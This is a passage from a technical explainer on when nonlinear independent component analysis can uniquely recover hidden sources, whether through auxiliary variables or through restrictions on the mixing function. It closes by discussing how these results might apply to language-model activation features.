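The spurious solutions in the last section only have to reproduce one distribution. A twist of the unit square, for example, can't be detected from the data. Suppose we also know when each observation was made, and the sources' distributions change over time. A spurious solution must then give independent outputs at every time, but a twist that preserves one distribution will usually change another.

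An *auxiliary variable* u is an observed quantity, such as a time segment or a class label, with which the distributions of the sources change and given which the sources are independent. In symbols,

log p(s | u) = log p(s₁ | u) + … + log p(s_n | u).

The mixing function must be the same for every value of the auxiliary variable u. The sources must be independent given u, but they can be dependent overall. For example, suppose two people both speak loudly by day and softly at night, and u records whether it is day or night. A loud sound from one then makes a loud sound from the other more likely, which the model allows as long as the two are independent within the day and within the night.

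### What a second segment adds

Let s₁ and s₂ be uniform on the unit square in a first time segment. In a second segment, let s₁ have the density 2s₁, so that large values are more common, while s₂ stays uniform. The twist from the last section preserves area, so the twisted variables are still uniform and independent in the first segment. In the second segment, they are dependent. The twist moves the point (0.2, 0.6) to about (0.28, 0.27), so the twisted variables have the density 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 at the new point. Outside the twisted disc, the density is still twice the first coordinate, whatever the second one is, so independence would require a density of 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 at the new point.

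The extra segment also helps find the true sources. At any data point, the density in the second segment divided by the density in the first is 2s₁. This holds for any smooth invertible mixing function, because the function stretches or squeezes space by the same factor in both segments. A third segment, in which s₂ has the density 2s₂ and s₁ is uniform, would likewise give the ratio 2s₂. An analyst can estimate both ratios from the data without knowing the mixing function.

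In this example only one source changes at a time. If several change together, each ratio combines several sources, and the analyst has to separate them.

### Subtracting a reference segment

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a proof. They assume that each source follows an exponential family, a type of distribution that includes the Gaussian and the Laplace. In segment τ, the log density of source i is

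bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(τ) qᵢ(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(τ).

The functions bᵢ and qᵢ are the same in every segment, while λᵢ(τ) changes between segments. Zᵢ(τ) makes the total probability equal 1. For a Gaussian source with mean 0 and changing variance, qᵢ(s) = −s²/2 and λᵢ(τ) is 1 divided by the variance. For a Laplace source with changing scale, qᵢ(s) = −|s|.

The log density of the observations in segment τ is then

log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(τ) qᵢ(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(τ)] + log |det J(x)|,

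where s = f⁻¹(x) and J is the Jacobian of f⁻¹. With a single segment, the Jacobian term makes spurious solutions possible, since a function that stretches space in the right places can flatten any density. But this term is the same in every segment. If we choose one segment as a reference, number it 0 and subtract its equation, the Jacobian and the functions bᵢ cancel:

log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(0)] qᵢ(sᵢ) + a constant.

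Suppose that a second model, with sources s̃ᵢ, functions q̃ᵢ and parameters λ̃ᵢ, gives the same distribution of data in every segment. The left side is then the same for both models, so the right sides must be equal too. This gives one equation for each segment other than the reference. Stacking n of them gives

L q(s) = L̃ q̃(s̃) + b,

where q(s) is the vector of all qᵢ(sᵢ), and each row of the matrix L holds the differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(0) for one segment. If L is invertible, we can multiply by L⁻¹:

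q(s) = A q̃(s̃) + c, with A = L⁻¹L̃.

The matrix A is also invertible. Otherwise some weighted sum of q₁(s₁), …, q_n(s_n) would be constant, which is impossible because each term varies with its own source. The subtraction therefore leaves only a matrix and a constant between the transformed versions of the two sets of sources, which could originally differ by an arbitrary nonlinear blend.

The proof needs n + 1 segments for n sources. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends it to sources with k changing parameters each, which need nk + 1 segments. Five Gaussian sources whose means and variances both change would need 11 segments.

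L must also be invertible, which having enough segments does not guarantee. If someone records two speakers and only turns the volume up and down, λ₁ and λ₂ always change in proportion, and L is not invertible however long the recording. The speakers have to get louder and softer in different patterns. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that parameters drawn independently at random from continuous distributions make L invertible with probability 1.

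Unlike the unrestricted model of the last section, this model can be tested when there are more segments than the minimum. Under the model, the log ratios for all segments must be weighted sums of the same n functions, plus constants, and real data can violate this condition.

### Removing the remaining matrix

Hyvärinen and Morioka remove A with linear ICA. In the simplest version of their model, with bᵢ = 0, each qᵢ has an upper limit, since otherwise the total probability would be infinite. A Gaussian variable has no upper limit, so qᵢ(sᵢ) is not Gaussian. Within each segment, the qᵢ(sᵢ) are also independent, and so are the q̃ᵢ(s̃ᵢ) of the rival model. Comon's theorem then implies that A only reorders and rescales.

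Khemakhem and colleagues reach the same conclusion without Comon's theorem. For Gaussian sources whose means and variances both change, each source s and its square s² must both be weighted sums of the rival sources and their squares. If s₁ contained a term in s̃₁ and another in s̃₂, then s₁² would contain their product. No weighted sum of s̃₁, s̃₂, s̃₁² and s̃₂² contains such a product, so s₁ can depend on only one rival source.

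When each source has only one function, their proof requires that function to both rise and fall, as −s² does. Suppose s₁² = as̃₁² + bs̃₂², with a and b both positive. The left side is zero wherever s₁ = 0, which is a whole curve because s₂ can take any value. The right side is zero only at the single point where both rival sources are zero. The two sides therefore can't be equal everywhere, so either a or b must be zero.

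Both arguments fail for Gaussian sources of equal, fixed variance when only their means change. If we rotate these sources, they are still independent Gaussians in every segment, with rotated means, which is the same rotation problem as in linear ICA. The analyst can undo the nonlinear mixing but still be left with an unknown linear one. This weaker result is known as *linear identifiability*.

When the matrix only reorders and rescales, the remaining ambiguity is usually harmless. But Hyvärinen and Morioka's method may return only the square or absolute value of a source, which loses its sign. They prove that the sign can be recovered in principle, because the surface where sᵢ = 0 divides the observations into a positive and a negative half, but they warn that this may be very hard to do.

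### Four versions of the method

*Time-contrastive learning*, the method Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, follows the proof closely. The analyst cuts a time series into segments and trains a neural network to recognise which segment a data point x came from. The last hidden layer computes n features of x, and the output layer takes one weighted sum of these features for each segment. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the sum for segment τ equals log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) plus a constant. The proof shows that this difference is also a weighted sum of the qᵢ(sᵢ). The features are therefore a linear transformation of the qᵢ(sᵢ), so linear ICA can separate the qᵢ(sᵢ).

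In 2017 the same two researchers studied sources whose distributions do not change over time but whose values depend on their own past. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) describes the method, *permutation-contrastive learning*, which trains a network to distinguish pairs of consecutive observations from pairs whose second observation comes from a random time. The sources can all have the same distribution, provided that their dependence on the past is strong enough and sufficiently non-Gaussian. A 2014 result by Sprekeler and colleagues had required each source to have a different pattern of correlation over time.

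Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner then allowed u to be any observed quantity, such as a class label, a position in an image, or text that accompanies an image. Their network distinguishes real pairs (x, u) from pairs with a shuffled u. This version does not assume an exponential family, so the proof uses derivatives. Let y be the outputs of a rival solution, and regard each true source sᵢ as a function of y. Since the outputs are independent given u, log p(y | u) is a sum of one-variable functions, and its mixed derivative with respect to two different outputs y_j and y_k is zero. Subtracting the same equation for a reference value of u again removes the Jacobian, which leaves

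Σᵢ [Dᵢ(u) · ∂²sᵢ/∂y_j∂y_k + Eᵢ(u) · (∂sᵢ/∂y_j)(∂sᵢ/∂y_k)] = 0.

Here Dᵢ(u) and Eᵢ(u) are the changes, relative to the reference, in the first and second derivatives of source i's log density. Every value of u gives another equation for the same 2n unknowns. If 2n of these equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns must be zero. Then (∂sᵢ/∂y_j)(∂sᵢ/∂y_k) = 0 for every pair of outputs, so each source depends on a single output.

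The *identifiable variational autoencoder* of Khemakhem and colleagues is a VAE in which the assumed distribution of the latent variables is again from an exponential family and depends on u. It allows noise in the observations and fewer sources than observed variables, and it can generate new data. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed identifiability for discrete observations in the published paper, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

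| Version | Auxiliary variable | Main condition on the sources | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive learning | Time segment | Exponential family, n + 1 segments, L of full rank | Order, and a function such as the square of each source |
| Permutation-contrastive learning | Previous observation | Sufficiently non-Gaussian dependence on own past | Order, and an invertible function of each source |
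| General auxiliary variables | Any observed quantity | 2n + 1 values with varied effects on the log densities | Order, and an invertible function of each source |
| Identifiable VAE | Any observed quantity | Exponential family, nk + 1 values, L of full rank | The same in most cases, but a linear mixing if only Gaussian means change |

### Recovery from limited data

Khemakhem and colleagues tested their identifiable VAE on artificial data with known sources. They generated five Gaussian sources in 40 segments of 1,000 points each, choosing the parameters at random for each segment. A neural network mixed the sources into five observed variables, and the researchers added a little noise. To score each method, they matched each output to the source it correlated with best and averaged the correlations. The identifiable VAE scored above 95%, while an ordinary VAE and two variants from the disentanglement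 literature failed to recover the sources.

The ordinary VAE had the same architecture apart from the part that depends on u, so the comparison is evidence that the segment labels explain the difference in results. But the data were designed to meet the theorem's assumptions, with far more segments than it requires. The simulation shows that training can find the right solution when the model is correct, which the theorem alone does not guarantee.

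In another simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues made the segments easy to recognise from one observed variable. Time-contrastive learning then classified the segments accurately but did not separate the sources. In theory the network should learn the exact density ratios, but with limited data it can classify well without learning them, so high classification accuracy does not prove that it has recovered the sources.

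The uniqueness theorems assume unlimited data and networks that can represent any function. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, drop both assumptions for the method with general auxiliary variables. They bound the average squared size of the mixed derivatives ∂²sᵢ/∂y_j∂y_k, which are zero after perfect separation. If the network can represent the required function exactly, the bound shrinks roughly as N^(−1/4) for N samples, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. The bound grows when the equations for different values of u are close to linearly dependent.

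A larger network can represent the required function more accurately, but it also needs more data. In one of Lyu and Fu's simulations, with two sources and five time segments, separation improved as they widened the network from 4 to 64 units per layer and then became worse.

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proposes a more favourable formula. The number of samples needed is of order

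(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of sources, ε is 1 minus the average correlation with the true sources, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Δ measures how much the source distributions differ between the two most similar values of u. According to this formula, halving the error takes only four times as much data.

Jiang's experiments give this prediction little support. According to the formula, raising the sample size from 500 to 10,000 should have cut the error by 78%. In the best of the training set-ups whose error did not simply rise, the fitted trend was a fall of about 0.4%. Jiang reports that 5,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.10 with ten sources and Δ = 1 in one experiment, but reports errors between 0.53 and 0.65 in another with the same sample size, number of sources and Δ. Jiang attributes the flat trend to training that does not reach the best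 solution. In a run that started near the true solution, the error did fall with more data, but only from 0.576 to 0.513.

The formula's condition on u is also too weak. It requires only Δ > 0, which holds if a single source changes between any two values of u. If only one of three sources changes, an analyst could still replace the other two with nonlinear mixtures of them that fit the data equally well in every segment, so no number of samples would be enough to recover all three sources.

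### Candidates for activation vectors

To apply these results to a language model, we would need an observed variable u such that the features in an activation vector are independent given u. Document type, position in the text and neighbouring tokens (the words or word pieces that the model reads) are natural candidates, but each has a different problem.

Document type has too few values to serve as the auxiliary variable. Even with one changing parameter per feature, 1,000 features would need at least 1,001 types, and the features would have to vary across those types in 1,000 linearly independent ways. The features are also unlikely to be independent given the document type, since features for courts and for judges probably occur together even within legal documents.

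Position takes thousands of values, but the features' parameters may not vary with it in enough independent ways. If the parameters of all features were linear combinations of the same few smooth curves over the length of a text, the rank of L could not exceed the number of curves.

Neighbouring tokens offer far more variety. Including more of them in u can explain more of the dependence between features, but it leaves the features less room to vary. In a model that processes text from left to right, the current and earlier tokens determine the activation vector, so given all of them, the features are constants and lack the smooth densities that the proofs require. A useful u would have to contain only part of this context, or later tokens such as the next one, which is also the model's training target.

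Hyvärinen and colleagues describe an extension, *independently modulated component analysis*, that relaxes the requirement of conditional independence. Sources may depend on each other as long as the dependence is the same for every u. This can work because a term in the log density that links several sources cancels in the subtraction step, along with the Jacobian, if it does not change with u. The link between courts and judges would then not prevent a unique solution if it were equally strong in every type of document. But links between features of text often vary with the subject. For instance, a feature for banks may occur with loans in financial news and with rivers in travel writing.

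*Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) uses context differently. Each source's auxiliary variable is its own values at all other times. Given these, the other sources must add no information about its current value. For positive densities, this is equivalent to the sources being independent as whole sequences. Liu proves uniqueness if the sources also depend on their own contexts in sufficiently different ways. Two Gaussian sources that depend on their contexts in the same way can still be rotated freely. The independence condition is implausible for text, where it would mean that a feature for questions at one position gives no information about a feature for answers at the next.

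These theorems allow at most as many sources as observed variables, and dictionaries usually have more features than that. Like the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, they also require the sources to have densities, which rules out features that are exactly zero on most inputs. With an auxiliary variable, it might still be possible to identify a smaller set of continuous variables behind the activations, but that would not show that a sparse dictionary is unique.

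The experiments of Hyvärinen and Morioka, Khemakhem and colleagues, Lyu and Fu, and Liu use simulated data, brain recordings, images and speech, not the activations of language models. Hyvärinen and Morioka trained their method on magnetic brain recordings from nine resting volunteers, then used the learned features to classify whether the volunteers were hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. The features gave higher accuracy than those of the other methods tested, which is evidence that they are useful. But nobody knows the true sources in a brain recording, so Hyvärinen and Morioka could not check whether their method had recovered them. Experiments on activations would have the same problem.

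## Which restrictions on the mixing function restore uniqueness

Without an auxiliary variable, an analyst can still rule out rival sets of sources by restricting the mixing function to a certain class. If a is a measure-preserving map, the rival sources s′ = a(s) need the mixing function f∘a⁻¹, so a class that contains f but not f∘a⁻¹ excludes them. The class of linear functions does this when the sources are non-Gaussian, and researchers have looked for larger classes that do the same.

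Most of these classes restrict J, the Jacobian of f. The i-th column of J, ∂f/∂sᵢ, describes how all the observed variables respond to a small change in source i. The j-th row describes how observed variable j responds to each source.

### Linear mixtures with distorted sensors

In a *post-nonlinear* mixture, the sources mix linearly and each sensor then distorts its own signal:

xⱼ = gⱼ(aⱼ₁s₁ + … + aⱼₙsₙ).

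Several microphones might record different linear mixtures of the same sources, with each microphone compressing loud sounds in its own unknown way. Taleb and Jutten proved in 1999 that the sources are identifiable under four conditions, which Eriksson (2004) lists in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*. The mixing matrix must be square and invertible, and it must have at least two nonzero entries in every row or in every column. The distortions must be differentiable and invertible, and each source must have a density that equals zero somewhere. If applying one function per sensor and then a matrix gives independent outputs, those outputs match the sources up to order, scale and a constant shift.

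A linear mixture of two bounded sources fills a parallelogram. The distortions bend its sides, and undoing the distortions straightens them. Eriksson cites an algorithm that uses this border.

The result can fail without the condition on the matrix. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and exponentially distributed, with x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ and no distortion. The sum s₁ + s₂ and the share s₂/(s₁ + s₂) are independent, a standard fact about exponential variables. Taking logarithms of both observed variables and subtracting the first from the second therefore gives independent outputs, log x₁ and log x₂ − log x₁, but each output depends on both sources. The last condition excludes Gaussian sources, as it should, but it also excludes Laplace sources, because their density is positive everywhere.

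If the analyst knows the distortions, the problem reduces to linear ICA. Eriksson describes a family of such models, including one in which positive sources multiply instead of adding, as in xⱼ = s₁^(aⱼ₁) s₂^(aⱼ₂). Taking logarithms makes this mixture linear.

### Choosing the least nonlinear solution

Zhang and Chan (2008), in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, allow any mixing function but penalise departures from linearity. Their method chooses outputs y that minimise

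I(y) + λ E‖x − (By + c)‖²,

where I(y) is the mutual information between the outputs, and B and c give the best linear reconstruction of the data from them. They regard Almeida's training set-up as a rough version of the same idea.

When the true mixture is linear, only a linear mixing function makes the penalty zero, so by Comon's theorem only the true sources remain. However, a linear function of incorrect sources can fit the data almost as well. In the earlier example with two uniform sources, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, a linear function of the true sources reconstructs the data exactly, while the best linear function of the two uniform Darmois outputs leaves about 3.5% of the variance unexplained.

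For nonlinear mixtures, Zhang and Chan analyse the alternative solutions produced by converting the sources to Gaussians, rotating them and converting them back. If the outputs are Gaussian, every rotation gives the same penalty, so the penalty can't be used to choose between them. In a simulated example with non-Gaussian sources and a fairly strong nonlinearity, the penalty was lowest at a rotation of about 11 degrees, so the outputs were close to the sources but still slightly mixed. The method does worse when the mixing function first applies one of these rotations and then something nearly linear, because it would recover the rotated variables instead of the sources.

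In simulations with mild nonlinearity, the penalty gave the fewest unwanted solutions across three kinds of two-source mixtures. But this method has no uniqueness theorem and no bound on the error for a given amount of nonlinearity.

### Maps that preserve angles

A *conformal map* can turn and stretch space differently at different points, but at any one point it stretches equally in all directions. Its Jacobian has the form J = λ(s)O(s), where λ(s) is a nonzero number and O(s) is an orthogonal matrix. One example with two sources is

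x₁ = s₁² − s₂², x₂ = 2s₁s₂,

for sources between 1 and 2. The columns of J are (2s₁, 2s₂) and (−2s₂, 2s₁), which are perpendicular and equally long.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that a conformal mixture of two sources is identifiable up to a rotation if the analyst knows where the mixing function sends one point. For two sources whose densities lie between positive bounds on an interval, Buchholz and colleagues removed the rotational ambiguity and the need for a known point. For three or more sources, their result requires at most one Gaussian source and a mild smoothness condition on the densities. In both cases, only the order, the signs, a constant shift and one scale factor shared by all the sources remain undetermined.

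The proof for three or more sources depends on how few conformal maps there are. By *Liouville's theorem*, every conformal map between regions of n-dimensional space, for n above 2, has the form

f(x) = b + αA(x − a)/‖x − a‖^ε,

where A is orthogonal and ε is either 0 or 2. With ε = 0, the map is a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling and a shift. With ε = 2, it also contains an inversion, which sends a point at distance r from a to distance 1/r in the same direction. Counting equations makes the theorem plausible. The conformal condition puts n(n+1)/2 − 1 equations on the n component functions of f. For n = 2 that is two equations for two functions, which leaves a great deal of freedom, but for n = 10 it is 54 equations for ten functions.

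Suppose that two conformal models f and f′ fit the same data. The map from one set of sources to the other is f′⁻¹∘f, which is also conformal, so Liouville's theorem gives its exact form and leaves only a few kinds of map to check. The local twist is not one of them, because it makes neighbouring rings slide past each other, which changes angles.

The class of conformal maps is small. In ten dimensions, 66 numbers specify a conformal map, while a matrix has 100 entries. Most linear mixtures are not conformal, including x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, consider the class too restrictive for most real processes. The class is much larger when there are more observed variables than sources, because the data then lie on a surface that can curve. For example, rolling up a sheet of paper preserves all angles on the sheet.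 The result of Buchholz and colleagues also covers this case, because f′⁻¹∘f still maps n-dimensional space to itself.

### Perpendicular influences

*Orthogonal coordinate transformations* keep the columns of J perpendicular but let their lengths differ, so JᵀJ is diagonal. In polar coordinates, for example, x₁ = r cos θ and x₂ = r sin θ, so increasing r moves a point outwards and changing θ moves it at right angles to that. The class contains every conformal map, even when each source is first transformed separately. It also contains many other maps, such as one that mixes sources 1 and 2 with one conformal map of the plane and sources 3 and 4 with another.

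Gresele and colleagues give a reason to expect perpendicular columns, in an approach they call *independent mechanism analysis*. It draws on a common assumption in causality research that the separate parts of a process are not fine-tuned to each other. For example, speakers at a party do not choose where to stand based on how the other speakers' voices reach the microphones. If each source's direction of influence were random, two such directions in a high-dimensional space would be nearly perpendicular.

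They measure departures from this ideal with a contrast,

c(s) = Σᵢ log‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log|det J(s)|,

and average it over the sources to get C. The determinant gives the volume of the slanted box that the columns of J span. The product of the columns' lengths gives the volume of a rectangular box with the same edge lengths. The slanted box is never larger, so c is never negative, and it is zero only when the columns are perpendicular. For polar coordinates the columns have lengths 1 and r and the determinant is r, so c = 0. Reordering the sources or transforming each one separately doesn't change C.

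If the observed variables depend on each other, C is positive for every Darmois solution. Gresele and colleagues also proved that, for a conformal f, the Gaussian rotations make C positive unless they only exchange the non-Gaussian sources with other sources. An analyst can therefore rule out both kinds of alternative solution if the true mixing function has C = 0.

The same two-source example shows what can happen if it doesn't. For x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, the columns of J are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the determinant is 1, so

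C = log 1 + log √2 − log 1 ≈ 0.35.

For z₁ at most ½, the Darmois outputs z₁ and z₂ produce the same data through x₁ = √(2z₁) and x₂ = z₂√(2z₁). The Jacobian has columns (1/x₁, z₂/x₁) and (0, x₁), and its determinant is again 1. Hence c = ½ log(1 + z₂²), which averages about 0.13, and the other half of the square gives the same average. The spurious solution has a lower contrast than the true solution, so an analyst who minimised C would choose the spurious one.

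Whitening the data first reverses the order. It turns the true mixture into a scaled rotation.

| Solution | C for the original data | C after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| True sources | 0.35 | 0 |
| Darmois outputs | 0.13 | 0.13 |

This is consistent with the theorems, which assume that the true mixing function has C = 0 in the coordinates of the data. Whether that assumption holds therefore depends on the coordinates as well as on the process behind the data.

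In experiments with conformal mixtures of five and seven sources, Gresele and colleagues trained 50 models for each setting and recovered the sources better when they penalised C. They did not prove that the sources are identifiable. The argument for conformal maps does not carry over, because combining two orthogonal coordinate transformations does not always produce another one. For example, the matrix for a rotation followed by unequal stretching of the axes generally does not have perpendicular columns.

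Any such theorem would also have to exclude some exceptions. For example, Buchholz and colleagues show that uniqueness fails if the distribution of the data doesn't change under rotation. In three dimensions, distance from the centre, latitude and longitude are then independent, wherever we place the poles. Moving the poles gives a new latitude and longitude that each depend on both of the old ones, and in all of these coordinate systems the Jacobian of the mixing function has perpendicular columns.

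Buchholz and colleagues proved *local identifiability* for orthogonal coordinate transformations, whose Jacobians have perpendicular columns. If the sources are uniform on a cube, such a function f cannot be smoothly deformed through other functions of the same kind without changing either the distribution of the data or the values of f near the faces of the cube. This excludes the twists, which can be increased gradually from zero inside a small disc. If f is linear and stretches the axes by random amounts before rotating them, the result holds with probability 1 even when the values near the faces are allowed to change. Neither result rules out another solution that no continuous path connects to the true one. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical cases are fully identifiable.

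They also cite several studies in which VAE training favoured perpendicular columns. This may help explain why such models often find meaningful factors.

### Maps that preserve volume

A *volume-preserving* map has det J = 1 everywhere. This is one equation no matter how many sources there are, and it does not make the sources identifiable.

For uniform sources, the twist is a counterexample because it preserves area. The Darmois alternative in the two-source example is also a counterexample, because its mixing function and the true one both have Jacobian determinant 1.

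For other sources, a rival must preserve both volume and the density of the sources. Buchholz and colleagues construct such rivals for any twice-differentiable density with a bounded gradient. In two dimensions, we can let each point (s₁, s₂) move with the velocity

(∂p/∂s₂, −∂p/∂s₁),

where p is the joint density of the sources. This velocity is perpendicular to the gradient of p, so each point slides along a contour line and keeps the same density. The flow also preserves area, because the two mixed second derivatives in its divergence cancel. Stopping it at any time gives a new set of sources with exactly the same distribution, so knowing that distribution doesn't help either.

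No finite number of labelled examples determines a volume-preserving map in three or more dimensions, because such a map can send any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size.

### Piecewise affine maps

A *piecewise affine* map divides the space of sources into regions and applies a matrix and a shift in each. Neural networks are piecewise affine if their units compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. Zheng and Zhang report that Kivva and colleagues (2022) worked without an auxiliary variable by assuming that the sources follow a Gaussian mixture, a distribution whose density is a weighted sum of Gaussian densities.

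This combination works because two finite Gaussian mixtures whose densities agree on a small region agree everywhere. Two invertible continuous models of this kind that fit the same data are both affine near almost any data point, so there the rival sources s′ are related to the true sources s by s′ = Ls + c. The densities of s′ and Ls + c therefore match in that small region. Both are finite Gaussian mixtures, so they match everywhere, and the distribution of the rival sources is an affine transformation of the true one.

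The last step is to rule out alternative solutions that use different matrices in different regions. Any two of these affine maps must produce the same distribution and agree on the boundary between their regions. They could then differ only by a reflection in the boundary, which would fold the space and make the whole map non-invertible. A single affine map therefore relates the two sets of sources, which is linear identifiability. If the sources are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, Comon's theorem reduces the ambiguity to order, scale and shift.

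This excludes the Darmois solutions, the twists and the Gaussian rotations as exact alternatives, because they are curved. But a piecewise affine map with enough pieces can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and a Gaussian mixture with enough components can approximate any density. A large network may therefore approximate a twist closely enough to fit a finite data set almost as well as the true solution does.

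### Sparse dependence on the sources

The next condition concerns which sources affect which observed variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) assumes *structural sparsity*, which means that for every source, there is a set of observed variables whose only common source is that one.

| Observed variable | Depends on |
|---|---|
| x₁ | s₁ and s₂ |
| x₂ | s₂ and s₃ |
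| x₃ | s₁ and s₃ |

Only s₁ affects both x₁ and x₃, only s₂ affects both x₁ and x₂, and only s₃ affects both x₂ and x₃. No observed variable has to depend on only one source, and the functions can be strongly nonlinear.

The analyst then fits a model with as few nonzero entries in the Jacobian as possible, because other solutions blend the sources and so should have denser Jacobians. Under further conditions, the fitted model provably recovers the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Zheng and colleagues use the same idea for linear mixtures of Gaussian sources, where multiplying the mixing matrix by a rotation leaves the distribution of the data unchanged but can change how many of the matrix's entries are nonzero.

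This sparsity differs from the kind SAEs rely on. A sparse Jacobian means that each observed variable depends on few sources. A k-sparse code means that few features are present in any one input, though each feature may affect every entry of the activation vector.

One of the further conditions requires, roughly, that zeros in the fitted Jacobian do not arise because effects cancel. Zheng and Zhang describe such cancellation as rare, but the Darmois construction produces it for any data. In the example above, the first Darmois output depends only on x₁, so x₁ responds to that output and to neither of the others. A change in the second output moves s₁ and s₂ together so that their effects on x₁ cancel. With three variables, the Jacobian of a Darmois solution has at most six nonzero entries, and the true Jacobian also has six, so sparsity alone can't exclude the Darmois solution. With ten sources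 and two per observed variable, the true Jacobian has 20 nonzero entries and the Darmois one has as many as 55, so sparsity is a far stronger argument.

With two sources and two observed variables, structural sparsity would require each variable to depend on a single source, so there could be no mixing. The condition is easier to meet when there are more observed variables than sources. Zheng and Zhang extend the theorem to this case and point out that an image has millions of pixels, while one or two suitable pixels may be enough for each source.

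In the 2022 theorem, a single source that violates the condition, such as a speaker in a crowded room whose voice reaches every microphone, removes the guarantee for all sources. The later paper shows that the other sources can still be identified if an auxiliary variable changes the distribution of the violating sources but not of the others. For k violating sources, the auxiliary variable must take at least k + 1 values.

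### Sufficiently different influences

Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, object that sparsity fails whenever every source affects every observed variable, and that exactly perpendicular influences are hard to justify. They propose a condition on the rows of J called *sufficiently diverse influence*. At every point, the rows must lie inside a diamond-shaped region, where a weighted sum of the absolute values of their entries is at most 1. The rows must also be spread widely enough that their convex hull contains the largest ellipsoid that fits inside that region. The hull's boundary may touch this ellipsoid only where the region's faces touch it. In practice, each source should dominate at least one observed variable that it raises and another that it lowers.

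The analyst trains an autoencoder to maximize the average of log det(JᵀJ), where J is its Jacobian, while reconstructing the data exactly and keeping the sum of absolute values in each row of J below a limit. The determinant is the squared volume of the parallelepiped spanned by the columns of J.

The simplest case shows why this separates the sources. It has two sources and four observed variables, and at some point the mixing function's matrix of derivatives has rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If T is the matrix of derivatives of the true sources with respect to a rival set, the rival's rows are plus and minus the two rows of T, and its volume is |det T| times the original. The absolute values in each row of T can sum to at most 1, so neither row is longer than 1, and |det T| is at most 1. It equals 1 only if each row has a single nonzero entry, ±1, and these entries are in different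 columns. A rival with the maximum volume therefore cannot blend the sources. Continuity then keeps the order of the sources the same at every point.

The theorem leaves only the order of the sources and a separate transformation of each one undetermined, and it does not require the sources to be independent. The condition as stated requires at least twice as many observed variables as sources. An analyst can supply half of these by adding the negative of every variable to the data, because a row and its negative obey the same limit. But there must still be at least as many original variables as sources.

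Nguyen and Fu tested the method on random neural-network mixtures of five sources into 60 variables. The average R² between recovered and true sources was 0.87, compared with 0.60 for a sparse Jacobian, 0.53 for the contrast of Gresele and colleagues and 0.47 for an ordinary autoencoder. They designed half of the observed variables to respond mainly to one source, as their condition requires, so the result is not evidence that this condition is more realistic than the others. With three sources, R² fell from 0.90 for 40 observed variables to 0.71 for 10 and 0.55 for 3.

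### The classes compared

| Restriction | Are the sources identifiable? | Remaining ambiguity | Effect on spurious solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-nonlinear | Yes, under four conditions | Order, scale, shift | Excludes them, but some return if the mixing matrix has too many zeros |
| Minimal nonlinear distortion | No theorem | Blends remain possible | Penalises them if the true mixture is nearly linear and the outputs are not Gaussian |
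| Conformal | Yes, with at most one Gaussian source, or two bounded sources | Order, sign, shift, common scale | Excludes all of them |
| Orthogonal coordinates (C = 0) | Unknown, but locally yes | Order and a function of each source, if the conjecture holds | Excludes Darmois solutions and twists, but not rotations of round data |
| Volume-preserving | No | Blends of the sources | Leaves twists and flows along contours |
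| Piecewise affine, Gaussian-mixture sources | Yes | An affine map, or order, scale and shift for independent non-Gaussian sources | Excludes them exactly, but not close imitations |
| Sparse Jacobian | Yes, if effects do not cancel | Order and a function of each source | Excludes denser rivals, but a Darmois solution can be equally sparse |
| Sufficiently diverse influence | Yes | Order and a function of each source | Excludes them by their smaller volume |

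### When the true map lies outside the class

Restricting the mixing function to a smaller class leaves fewer alternative solutions, but the class is also less likely to contain the true function. If it doesn't, sometimes no function in the class fits, and the analyst learns that the assumption was wrong. For example, no conformal unmixing can turn a strongly post-nonlinear mixture of several bounded sources into independent outputs if the border of the data has the wrong shape. At other times a wrong function fits perfectly, as when linear ICA returns s₁ and s₂ although the true sources were z₁ and z₂. Uniqueness then makes the error harder to notice, because repeated runs will agree on the same wrong answer.

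Real mixing functions will usually satisfy these conditions only approximately, so it matters whether a small violation causes only a small error. Buchholz and colleagues point to a result of this kind for rotations: if the Jacobian of a map is close to some rotation at every point, the whole map is close to a single rotation. They suggest looking for similar results for the larger classes. Nguyen and Fu relax their theorem by requiring their condition to hold exactly at only a finite number of points. If there are enough of these points, they are closely spaced, and the functions are sufficiently regular, the average error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of points.

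### Which conditions an analyst could check in a network

For a language model, the sources would be concepts such as the tense of a sentence or the mood of its speaker, and the observed variables would be the entries of an activation vector. An analyst could estimate a column of J by writing pairs of texts that differ in one concept and subtracting their activation vectors. Text changes in steps, so this gives a finite difference rather than a derivative, but it would be enough for a rough test of whether the influences of the chosen concepts are perpendicular, sparse or diverse.

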